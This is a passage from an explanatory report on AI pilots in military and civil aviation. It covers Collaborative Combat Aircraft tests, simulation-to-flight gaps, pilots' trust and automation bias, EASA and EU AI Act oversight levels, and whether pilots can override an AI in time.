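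In November 2026, Saab announced that it had also flown its own AI on the Gripen E. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) mentions millions of hours of simulated training, but not how many hours the AI flew or what it flew against.

### Combat aircraft with nobody aboard

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. The two models are General Atomics's YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that each uses two layers of software. An autopilot handles basic flying, and an "AI pilot" above it turns a person's broad instructions into specific manoeuvres.

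Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* reports that in February 2026 a YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours with this upper layer switched on while an operator on the ground sent it commands. On 6 April, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) confirms that the aircraft was a total loss and nobody was injured. Flights resumed six weeks later with new software.

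The investigators blamed the autopilot, not the AI pilot, because the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, describes the autopilot as a nonlinear inversion design, which uses a model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements needed to produce a desired motion. If the model has the wrong weight or balance, the calculated movements will be wrong too. This is conventional control engineering, so the crash is not evidence against learned controllers. It does show that a short flight record can guarantee little. The company's president told Trimble that the new autopilot had made only about 43 flights, while its standard autopilot had logged 9.3 million hours.

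In June, the Air Force gave both companies production contracts. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) describes a July exercise in which airmen refuelled YFQ-44As, loaded them with inert missiles and flew them alongside crewed aircraft. In October, an F-22 pilot in flight gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical orders, and the aircraft worked out the manoeuvres itself, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* (2026).

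*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that several of the aircraft flew in formation and practised long-range combat tactics in November. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) later described a YFQ-42A firing an AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert.

These flights show what the aircraft can do, but not how much of the flying is learned. Shield AI's Hivemind software, which flew the formation, combines several techniques and uses reinforcement learning only "where appropriate", the company says. A successful autonomous flight may therefore depend heavily on rules that engineers wrote by hand.

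### Why flight differs from simulation

A simulator is always simpler than the real world, and a learned controller can come to depend on the simplifications. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of research on very small drones, gives the example of motors. Simulators often assume that a motor responds instantly to a command. On real drones of this size, the response has a time constant τ of about 0.15 seconds. For a simple lag of this kind, the share of a commanded change that the motor has made after t seconds is

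1 − e^(−t/τ)

The motor takes 0.15 seconds to make 63% of a commanded change and 0.45 seconds to make 95% of it. A controller that sends 50 commands a second has to send its second command after 0.02 seconds, when the motor has made only about 12% of the first change. If the controller was trained with motors that respond instantly, it may send too strong a command and overshoot.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) measured the gap for drones. It used a score that adds up the tracking error e over time and gives more weight to errors that persist:

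ITAE = ∫ t |e(t)| dt

Every method tested scored 35–60% worse in real experiments than in simulation. The drones still settled on the right value, so most of the loss came from how they reached it. The methods included classical optimal control as well as reinforcement learning, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the simulator rather than from learning.

Larger aircraft show similar problems. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* reports that in one flight of the interception drone, the throttle dropped as soon as the learned controller took over and needed 0.7 seconds to recover. In ACE, test pilots found that Shield AI's controller closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, so engineers added a distance-based limit on closing speed to its training.

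One remedy is to randomly vary simulator conditions, such as weight, delays and wind, from one practice flight to the next. The controller then can't rely on any single combination, and the real aircraft should fall within the range it has practised. HAVE REMY used this method. Its engineers also recreated in simulation what the aircraft had done in flight, which let them test and deliver corrections within hours.

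Learned control has also moved from simulation to real flight in space, though under gentle conditions. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025) reports that a controller trained by reinforcement learning flew Astrobee, a small free-flying NASA robot, inside the International Space Station. The robot undocked, rotated, moved and docked again. When undocking, it stopped short of its half-metre target but stayed within the accepted margin. The paper describes this as the first time that reinforcement learning had controlled a free-flying robot in microgravity. Much less can go wrong with a slow robot in a cabin than with a spacecraft docking from outside, where a mistake could waste scarce fuel or damage both vehicles.

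### What a safety pilot can hide

A flight with a safety pilot tests the AI and its safeguards together. As with a controller and its monitor, the crash rate is the rate of dangerous situations multiplied by the share that the safeguards miss. If the AI gets into danger on one flight in ten and the safeguards rescue it 999 times in 1,000, the aircraft will crash about once in 10,000 flights. Without the pilot, the remaining safeguards might catch only nine cases in ten, and the same AI would crash about once in 100 flights. A few dozen crewed flights would probably end without a crash even if the AI often got into danger, so the absence of crashes is very little evidence of how often it does.

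The number of interventions would be much more informative, provided it includes both automatic safety trips and pilots' takeovers. Once a safeguard has stepped in, nobody can tell whether the AI would have recovered by itself, so the count is closer to an upper limit on how often the AI would have crashed, as long as the safeguards missed nothing.

Flights can also be counted together as evidence of a low crash rate only if the software stays the same. ACE's 21 flights without a crash would, at best, rule out a crash rate above about one in seven flights. But TWZ reports that engineers reprogrammed the AI almost daily. This is a good way to improve a controller, but it meant that no single version flew all 21 flights.

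The YFQ-42A's autopilot illustrates the problem. A system that crashed on average once in 43 flights would have about a 60% chance of completing 21 flights without a crash, so a programme as long as ACE would probably not reveal such a fault.

Crewed tests can also leave the AI untested in some stages of flight. The HAVE REMY crews took off and landed by hand, and the AI flew only the evasive manoeuvres in between. An uncrewed aircraft has to handle every stage, and the YFQ-42A crashed just after take-off, which the HAVE REMY tests left to the crew.

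Safety pilots are still useful in early tests. They can save an aircraft and its data when both would otherwise be lost, and can report behaviour that no sensor would flag, such as an approach that feels too aggressive. Designers can keep automatic limits when they remove the pilot, but each safety trip on the X-62A gives control to a person in the cockpit. An uncrewed aircraft needs something else to take over.

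## When do pilots trust an automated partner too much or too little?

A safety pilot has to keep deciding whether to leave the flying to the AI. A pilot who trusts it too much may notice an error too late, and one who trusts it too little may switch off a system that works. EASA warned Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 that people who work with AI may make either mistake.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

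*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the most widely used account, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Hobbs and Li define trust as the willingness to accept vulnerability, which in this account is closer to an intention.

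The distinction between trust and reliance matters because a pilot may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or doubt it but use it anyway because there is too much else to do. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants used an aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the experiment for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants' use of the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups reported no difference in trust, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in use.

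A system's trustworthiness is how well it can do the job. Overtrust is trust that exceeds this ability, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it. Overtrust can lead to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice that a faulty navigation system was taking them off course until the ship ran aground. Undertrust can lead to disuse. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

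Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, but matching on average is not enough. Lee and See add *resolution*, which is how much trust changes when the system's ability changes, and *specificity*, which is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. Suppose an AI intercepts other aircraft well but was never trained in icing conditions. A pilot who trusts it equally in all conditions will trust it too little on a clear day or too much in icing.

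Lee and See trace trust to three kinds of information: what the system has done (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. This is a particular problem with learned controllers, because a pilot can't tell much about how a neural network works from its weights.

### How researchers measure calibration

To find out whether people rely on a system appropriately, researchers need to know when it was right. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated aid recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. The table converts the average results into counts per 100 missions for students whose display showed little of the aid's reasoning.

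| | Aid is right (75 missions) | Aid is wrong (25 missions) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts the advice | 64 (appropriate reliance) | 7 (misuse) |
| Person rejects the advice | 11 (disuse) | 18 (appropriate rejection) |

The students chose correctly on 82 missions. In 20 practice missions without the aid, they had chosen correctly 84% of the time. The aid made them about two seconds faster but no more accurate.

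The overall acceptance rate says little about calibration. Someone who accepted three-quarters of the advice at random would match the aid's reliability exactly and still be right on only about 62 missions in 100. Accepting everything would do better, with 75. What helps is accepting the right advice and rejecting the wrong advice, and researchers separate that skill from a general habit of agreeing:

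d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right advice that the person accepts, and F is the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is zero. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong. A negative c means they lean towards agreeing. In the table, H is 0.85 and F is 0.28, so d′ is about 1.6 and c is about −0.2.

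Agreement can also be a coincidence, because the person might have made the same choice alone. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a way to check this with people who guard drones against cyberattack. The researchers recorded each decision before and after the person saw the AI's output, so they could count how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. If the second figure falls, people may be giving up good judgements for bad advice.

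DARPA tried to measure pilots' trust in AI during flight as part of its Air Combat Evolution programme. In 2021, the agency described flights in an L-29 jet trainer in which a pilot in the rear seat managed a simulated battle while the AI seemed to be flying the aircraft. A safety pilot in front was moving the controls as the AI directed. Instruments recorded the rear pilot's physical responses and head movements, to show how often the pilot looked up from the battle to check on the flying. How often a pilot checks is an indirect measure of trust, because a pilot who seldom looks up may trust the AI or may be too busy.

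### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is failing to watch an automated system often enough, so that a person misses a fault or notices it late. Automation bias is adopting a system's suggestion instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming*, link both to trust that is out of proportion to what the system can do.

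A death in Tempe, Arizona, is the best-documented case of complacency with a learned system. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, had been looking at a phone. It also faulted Uber for doing too little to prevent complacency. The safety driver had the same role as the safety pilot in an X-62A, but much less training and a far duller task.

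Trust in a safety device can also change how people act before anything goes wrong. The War on the Rocks article *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* cites findings that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. Researchers worry that F-16 pilots may likewise take more risks because they trust Auto GCAS's warning chevrons. According to the article, later research found the link between safety measures and risk-taking to be less simple than early studies had suggested.

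Choosing suspicious people is the wrong way to deal with complacency. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high for complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The result shows that someone's general attitude to machines is a poor guide to how well they will monitor one. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the evidence.

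### Thirty-two pilots and a closed airport

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) provides the clearest evidence on automation bias among pilots. The study put 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, with a median of 2,500 flight hours, in an A320 simulator with a tablet that helped them choose where to divert. One group of eight had only a map and a table of airports. Another also received up to three recommended airports when an emergency began. A third received no recommendations, but coloured hints marked possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight. The last group had hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

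In the key scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing. The AI on the tablet recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but it did not account for traffic, and many other aircraft would also be heading there. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information shown in the table. They counted any pilot who chose Hanover without considering traffic as over-relying on the AI.

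| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Map and table only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The difference between six and one was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the true size of the difference is very uncertain. The other two increases could easily be due to chance. The last column also weakens the contrast, because two of the pilots without AI support avoided Hanover for unrelated reasons, such as Berlin being closer, without noticing the trap.

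The pilots' reasoning is more informative than the totals. Two pilots in the recommendations group thought of traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options. Hints could also mislead pilots. The tablet marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, and some pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they judged the runways perfectly usable.

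In another scenario, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea and the tablet favoured Casablanca. Of the 32 pilots, 31 chose it, but so did seven of the eight who had no AI support, so the pilots' agreement with the tablet does not show that they relied strongly on the AI.

The recommendations came from a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, and the pilots were new to the tool. With months of practice, they might have learned to think about traffic or stopped thinking about it altogether.

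### What makes trust rise and fall?

Hobbs and Li divide trust into three layers. *Dispositional* trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age and personality. *Situational* trust depends on the circumstances, such as workload. *Learned* trust comes from experience with a particular system. Profession also matters. In one study that Lee and See cite, pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did. Tatasciore and colleagues tested students, so their results may understate how readily pilots accept advice.

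People often start out expecting automation to be perfect, so its first mistake can greatly reduce their trust. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* links this expectation to a tendency to underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. It also cites a rule of thumb that an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time may be worse than no aid, partly because people keep using it to save effort.

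Trust can recover after an automated system makes a mistake. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had people make three trips in a driving simulator with a car that drove itself but sometimes needed them to take over. When the automation failed on the third trip, trust fell immediately and then recovered fully. On an earlier, riskier trip, drivers had trusted the system less, watched it more and taken control more often than on a low-risk one. That is a sensible response to danger, although drivers in a simulator know that a crash can't hurt them.

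In the experiment reported in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, an automated aid's initial reliability affected how much people trusted it, but their trust did not follow later changes in reliability, even though they received immediate feedback on their own performance. A pilot who first sees an AI in its best demonstrations may therefore keep trusting it too much.

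False alarms gradually reduce trust, and they led pilots to turn off the older ground-warning systems. One remedy is an alarm with several levels, such as "potentially too high" and "too high". Tatasciore and colleagues cite studies in which such alarms worked better than an on-off warning, probably because people could judge how likely the danger was.

Hobbs and Li note that an operator overwhelmed by a high workload may rely more on automation. Pilots have the least time to check the AI when the flight is most demanding, so their reliance may increase without any increase in trust.

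### Does more transparency help?

A common proposal is to show people more of the system's reasoning. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers thought aloud while they watched two AI agents manage simulated traffic. The display marked which aircraft were relevant to each agent's decisions. The controllers could see that one agent was treating a fast aircraft behind a slower one as a risk, although the gap was closing at only 12 knots and would take 25 minutes to shrink by five nautical miles. From the display, they could tell that the agent was too cautious, which they could not have done from its instructions alone.

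Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether such information improves decisions. For half of the missions, the students saw graphs showing how the aid had calculated each vehicle's score and which conditions, such as rain, it had included. With the graphs, they accepted 91% of the right advice, up from 85% with the simple display, but rejected about the same share of the wrong advice (73% versus 72%). By the formulas above, d′ rises to about 2.0 and c moves to about −0.4, which means a stronger tendency to agree with the aid.

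The graphs contained what the students needed to catch the errors. For instance, if the aid had overlooked rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph. Many students evidently didn't compare the two, and an explanation can make advice look well founded to someone who never checks it. The researchers also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

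Confidence ratings, which seem a more direct solution, were accurate but produced no overall benefit. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers told them meant 90% or 60%. The ratings helped these students in some cases and hurt them in others. The students accepted 36% of the wrong advice when the aid was highly confident, compared with 26% when it was somewhat confident.

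Students with confidence ratings and the simple display got 83 of 100 missions right. They would have done better by always accepting the aid's highly confident advice and ignoring the rest. The aid was highly confident on 50 missions and right on 45 of those. Students would have got about 41 of the other 50 right on their own if they did as well as in practice, for a total of about 86. A pilot can't apply such a rule without knowing their own accuracy as well as the AI's.

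In a study of in-flight icing by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, pilots who saw an aid's confidence as it changed were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, many of them routinely rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

The evidence that transparency adds workload is weaker than the evidence that it encourages agreement. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues warn that excessive or irrelevant information can overwhelm people, but the students found the task slightly easier with the graphs and decided about a second faster. They sat at a desk, with up to 25 seconds per decision and no other tasks. The result might differ for a pilot who is also flying an approach and talking to air traffic control.

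### What EASA asks designers to provide

In its 2024 guidance, EASA calls information for the pilot *operational explainability*, to distinguish it from the technical explanations that engineers and accident investigators need. EASA expects explanations to be clear, relevant to the task, suitably detailed, well timed and valid. An explanation is relevant if the pilot can use it to judge whether the AI's decision is appropriate. It might cover the AI's goal, the factors it weighed or the source of its weather data.

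The right time for an AI to explain an action depends on the action. If it is about to lower the landing gear, the crew should know beforehand, because this changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may be of no use until afterwards. The amount of detail should suit the pilot's experience, since a long explanation takes effort to absorb and a pilot may not understand a very short one. EASA wants pilots to be able to ask for more detail, and to adjust the level of detail where the system allows it.

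Designers should also make the system show a confidence level for each output. The system should monitor whether its inputs are within its operational design domain, the stated conditions it is designed for, and warn the pilot about unsafe conditions in time to act. Training has to cover what to do when this monitoring flags a possible problem. EASA treats knowledge from training as a kind of advance explanation, because pilots can use it to interpret the AI's behaviour when they have no time to read anything.

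The Hanover scenario shows how a system could have most of these features and still mislead pilots. The airports, weather and fuel were within the range the tablet was built for, so a monitor would not have flagged a problem. The tablet's confidence score would also have been high, because it could not reflect a factor that the software left out. A list of the factors considered might have helped, but the pilots had already been told that the AI ignored anything not in the table.

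Having pilots practise with specific failures looks more promising than giving them a general warning. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that the simulators used to test spacecraft autonomy could later help operators learn how a system behaves and where its limits are. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, naval specialists propose that aviators start flying with autonomous aircraft during basic training, and that those aircraft report their own faults as a human wingman would. Both are proposals without trial results. A direct test would have one group of pilots practise a diversion in which the tablet fails to account for traffic, then check whether they catch a different omission better than pilots who were only warned.

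### Why high trust is not a goal

Increasing pilots' trust, which developers of military AI often speak of doing, is a good aim only if pilots trust the system too little. EASA points out that an explanation which reveals a malfunction will not raise trust, and it shouldn't. Measuring only trust can also make a design feature look more successful than it is. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, students without confidence ratings rated their trust at 2.58 out of 5 with the graphs and 2.29 without them, but the graphs made them hardly any better at rejecting wrong advice.

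How readily a pilot should accept advice also depends on what each mistake costs. In the standard model behind d′ and c, the value of c that keeps the total cost lowest is

best c = (1/d′) × ln[(share wrong × cost of accepting wrong advice) / (share right × cost of rejecting right advice)]

If both mistakes were equally harmful, the students with the simple display should have leaned towards agreeing even more than they did, with c at about −0.7, because three-quarters of the advice was right. If accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the best c is zero. If it does 100 times as much harm, the best c is about +2.2, and the person should reject nearly everything. A pilot should therefore readily accept a radio frequency suggested by an aid but be very reluctant to follow its suggestion to descend through cloud near mountains, even if the aid is equally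 reliable in both cases.

Too little trust is also a problem. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues note that a person who feels obliged to check everything the AI does may end up with more work than if they had no AI. In a single-seat fighter, that work would take the pilot's attention away from other aircraft and the ground.

How much pilots should trust an AI can also change with each software update. When engineers reprogram an AI almost daily, as they did in Air Combat Evolution, each change could remove a weakness that the pilots had learned to watch for or introduce one they had never seen. Before the next flight, a safety pilot needs to know what changed and how the new version failed in simulation.

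## When must a person be able to override the AI, and can they do it in time?

A pilot who correctly judges that the AI is wrong still has to take over before the mistake becomes irreversible. European rules and guidance call for people to be able to override most kinds of cockpit AI, but they don't specify how many seconds a person must have to do it. The time available depends heavily on height and speed, so an override can be a strong safeguard in cruise but useless on approach.

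### What the rules ask for

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the EU AI Act's provision on human oversight, covers AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. People overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it isn't working properly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output in any situation, and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that overseers need the competence, training and authority for the role. In aviation, these requirements apply through EASA's own rules, which must take them into account.

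A stop button works for a factory robot, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. If someone overrides its AI by switching it off, a person or another system must be ready to take over. Article 14 leaves it to designers and operators to make sure of this.

EASA's 2024 guidance defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other team member's approval, and it ties each level of AI to the authority the person keeps.

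| Level | Person's authority | What the person can override |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Assistance | Full | Nothing to override, because the person makes every decision |
| 2A: Cooperation | Full | Every decision and every action |
| 2B: Collaboration | Partial | Every action, though the AI takes some decisions fairly independently |
| 3A: Safeguarded automation | Limited | Selected decisions and actions, after an alert, when safety or security requires it |
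| 3B: Non-supervised automation | None | Nothing |

At Level 2A, EASA expects the system to give feedback early enough for the pilot to check or veto what it is doing. EASA also expects the system to tolerate a pilot's errors, for example by reading back an entry before acting on it. If the AI fails, it should diagnose the failure, propose a solution and help the pilot carry it out.

EASA wants an AI system to distinguish between three kinds of failure in itself: not working at all, working but giving inappropriate output, and working from unreliable information. A simple self-test can find the first. The other two are much harder to detect from within the system, because a network that could detect its own bad output would seldom produce it. EASA's guidance also offers a simpler remedy, which is to let the user switch off the learned function and have a conventional backup take over.

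### Splitting a descent between pilot and AI

Cooperation and collaboration differ in who can change the division of work. In EASA's terms, the *allocation scheme* is the full set of tasks the AI could take on, and the *allocation pattern* is the set it has at a given moment. Designers fix the scheme at both levels, but they fix the pattern in advance only in cooperation, where the AI helps the pilot reach the pilot's own goal. In collaboration, the pilot and the AI share a goal and can reassign tasks during the flight. A pilot might tell the AI to handle the radio until landing, or ask it to run a single check while the pilot talks to a controller.

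In EASA's example of collaboration, the AI manages speed during a descent, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim. Each task can be assigned to only one of them at a time, so the pilot does not use the throttle.

When the pilot controls pitch and the AI controls speed, the pilot's changes in pitch also affect speed. Suppose the pilot steepens the descent from 3° to 5° when the AI has already closed the throttle and fully extended the airbrakes. The steeper slope adds about 0.34 m/s² of acceleration along the flight path, which would raise the speed by some 20 knots in 30 seconds if drag stayed the same. The AI has no control left to prevent this, so it has to warn the pilot or ask for control of the pitch. This is why EASA makes communication essential for collaboration but not for cooperation.

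Reassigning tasks in flight can also confuse pilots about which tasks are theirs. EASA warns of errors of omission, in which the pilot believes the AI is doing a task that is currently assigned to the pilot. Conventional automation has already caused this kind of accident. In July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The crew believed the autothrottle was controlling their speed, but the pilot's earlier selections had put it in a mode where it no longer did so. The speed fell to about 103 knots, 34 below the target. The pilots could have increased thrust themselves at any time, but they acted too late because they thought the autothrottle would do it.

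In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues note that when one team member performs an activity and another is responsible for the result, the responsible member has the extra task of monitoring the other. An AI that takes over the throttle therefore relieves the pilot of only part of that work, because the pilot has to check what the AI does.

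### If the person is remote or absent

At Level 3, the AI has full authority to make and carry out decisions. EASA's June 2026 draft guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, opens the way to operations in which the person is remote or not present at all.

An operator who oversees 20 drones cannot watch each of them, so supervision at Level 3A can catch only the errors that the system detects. If a learned controller makes an error that its monitors do not detect, the operator gets no alert and never uses the override. A pilot in the cockpit, by contrast, may notice an odd noise or a runway in the wrong place without an alert.

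According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the draft, EASA proposes two forms of oversight for Level 3, both meant to satisfy Article 14. In *remote oversight*, a person steps in when alerted. In *delegated oversight*, an independent system does the job of a watchful person. Remote oversight fits the article's wording fairly well. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with it, because Article 14 requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee a system while it is in use. An independent system might well be safer than a bored person supervising 20 drones, but it is a form of run time assurance rather than human oversight in the usual sense.

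The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people must remain the sole decision-making authority. It warns against rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Read literally, this position would rule out Level 2B as well as Level 3. It would also be hard to reconcile with Auto GCAS if that system used AI, because Auto GCAS saves pilots by acting without their approval.

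### Five steps before the aircraft recovers

An override takes longer than moving a switch. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a response, decide to intervene and move the controls. The aircraft then needs time to respond. The override works only if

notice + understand + decide + act + aircraft's response < time until the limit

Suppose a learned controller in level flight wrongly begins a descent at v = 15 m/s, or about 3,000 feet per minute, and the aircraft must stay at least 100 metres above the ground. Once the pilot pulls up, the aircraft can slow its descent by a = 0.3 g, or 2.9 m/s². It loses another v²/(2a), about 38 metres, before it levels off. The time left for the four human steps is

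time left = (height − 100 − 38) / 15

An alert pilot might need one second to notice, two to understand, one to decide and one to act, or five in total. A pilot who is busy with something else might need five seconds to notice, six to understand, three to decide and one to act, or 15 in total. The table compares these illustrative figures with the time left.

| Height when the error begins | Time left | Alert pilot (5 s) | Busy pilot (15 s) |
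|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 0.8 s | Too late | Too late |
| 300 m | 10.8 s | In time | Too late |
| 600 m | 31 s | In time | In time |
| 10,000 m | 11 minutes | In time | In time |

At 300 metres, the busy pilot would level off 37 metres above the ground. An alarm that cut the time to notice from five seconds to one would reduce the total to 11 seconds, which is still slightly too long. At 150 metres, no pilot could keep the aircraft above the limit, so the protection has to come from an automatic monitor or from not using the learned controller in that part of the flight.

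Average times also make an override look safer than it is. Suppose the alert pilot's total time has a median of five seconds, with 95% of takeovers lasting between about 1.5 and 16 seconds. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common pattern for human response times, about one takeover in ten would exceed the 10.8 seconds available at 300 metres. A designer who used only the median would see a comfortable margin of almost six seconds.

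Designers can also calculate the minimum height at which the slowest pilot they want to allow for could still override the AI in time. If that pilot needs 15 seconds, the same calculation gives 363 metres. The safety case should count the override as a safeguard against this error only above that height.

### How long do pilots take?

Under FAA guidance on testing autopilots, the test pilot waits three seconds after recognising a failure in cruise, or one second on approach, before starting to recover. These delays represent an ordinary pilot's reaction time, but they start only when the test pilot recognises the failure, so they exclude most of the time it takes to notice it.

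The investigation of US Airways Flight 1549, which ditched in the Hudson River in January 2009 after birds disabled both engines, shows how much the middle steps of recognising the problem and choosing what to do matter. In simulators, some pilots who turned back immediately after the bird strike reached a runway. The investigators then tried one run with a 35-second delay to allow for those steps, and it ended in a crash. One run is a small sample, but the real crew could not have turned back immediately, as the successful pilots did, because they did not know beforehand what was about to happen.

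Surprise also makes pilots less accurate. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots recover a simulated aircraft from a stall, once when they expected it and once when they didn't. All of them had practised a four-part recovery procedure beforehand. For three of the four parts, significantly fewer pilots followed the procedure when the stall was a surprise. Steve Casner and colleagues (2013) found something similar with 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots handled emergencies well when they were presented as in training, but their responses varied much more when the same emergencies came unannounced.

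These pilots were already flying or closely watching the aircraft. The best measurements of people returning to control after a period of automation come from cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers hurry more in an emergency, and pilots are better trained, so these figures do not transfer directly to aircraft. But the longest time was about thirteen times the shortest, so a system designed for a typical person could give slower people too little time to take over.

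People may be better at monitoring than is often assumed. Neogi and colleagues point out that a famous 1951 report on dividing work between people and machines called people poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general. A pilot who has to compare the AI's plan with their own every few minutes has an active task, unlike one who just waits for something to go wrong.

### What happens to skills that pilots seldom use?

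An override returns the aircraft to the person at a difficult moment, when the automation has failed or met something it can't handle. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the better an automatic system is, the less practice its operator gets for these moments.

Evidence from pilots suggests that handling skills fade less than the thinking that flying requires. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a 747 simulator while varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were rusty but mostly intact. They had more frequent and serious trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in navigation and recognising failed instruments. A person needs these skills to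 understand what an AI has done wrong.

Manual flying skill still depends on practice. In *Flying the Needles* (Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand in a simulator, and recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. A veteran who has spent years supervising an AI could therefore be a worse backup than a less experienced pilot who flies by hand every week.

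In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the Airbus A330 stalled. The aircraft took almost four and a half minutes to reach the sea, and all 228 people aboard died. The crew had the time and the controls to recover, but they did not understand that the aircraft had stalled.

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the risk of de-skilling among the items developers should assess. But an assessment before certification can only predict de-skilling, because pilots lose skills over years of service. Airlines would have to test pilots regularly without the AI and schedule enough manual flying to keep their test results acceptable.

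A pilot who is out of practice can still contribute. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of the incidents, and no checklist or procedure covered over 45% of those malfunctions. The study includes only incidents that ended well, so it cannot show how often pilots fail, but it is evidence that they can solve problems without a written procedure. Such problems would be especially hard for a learned controller trained on foreseen failures.

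### The 737 MAX: an override that had to be repeated

In the two 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor set off software called MCAS. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5° in just over nine seconds. A pilot could stop it with the trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them.

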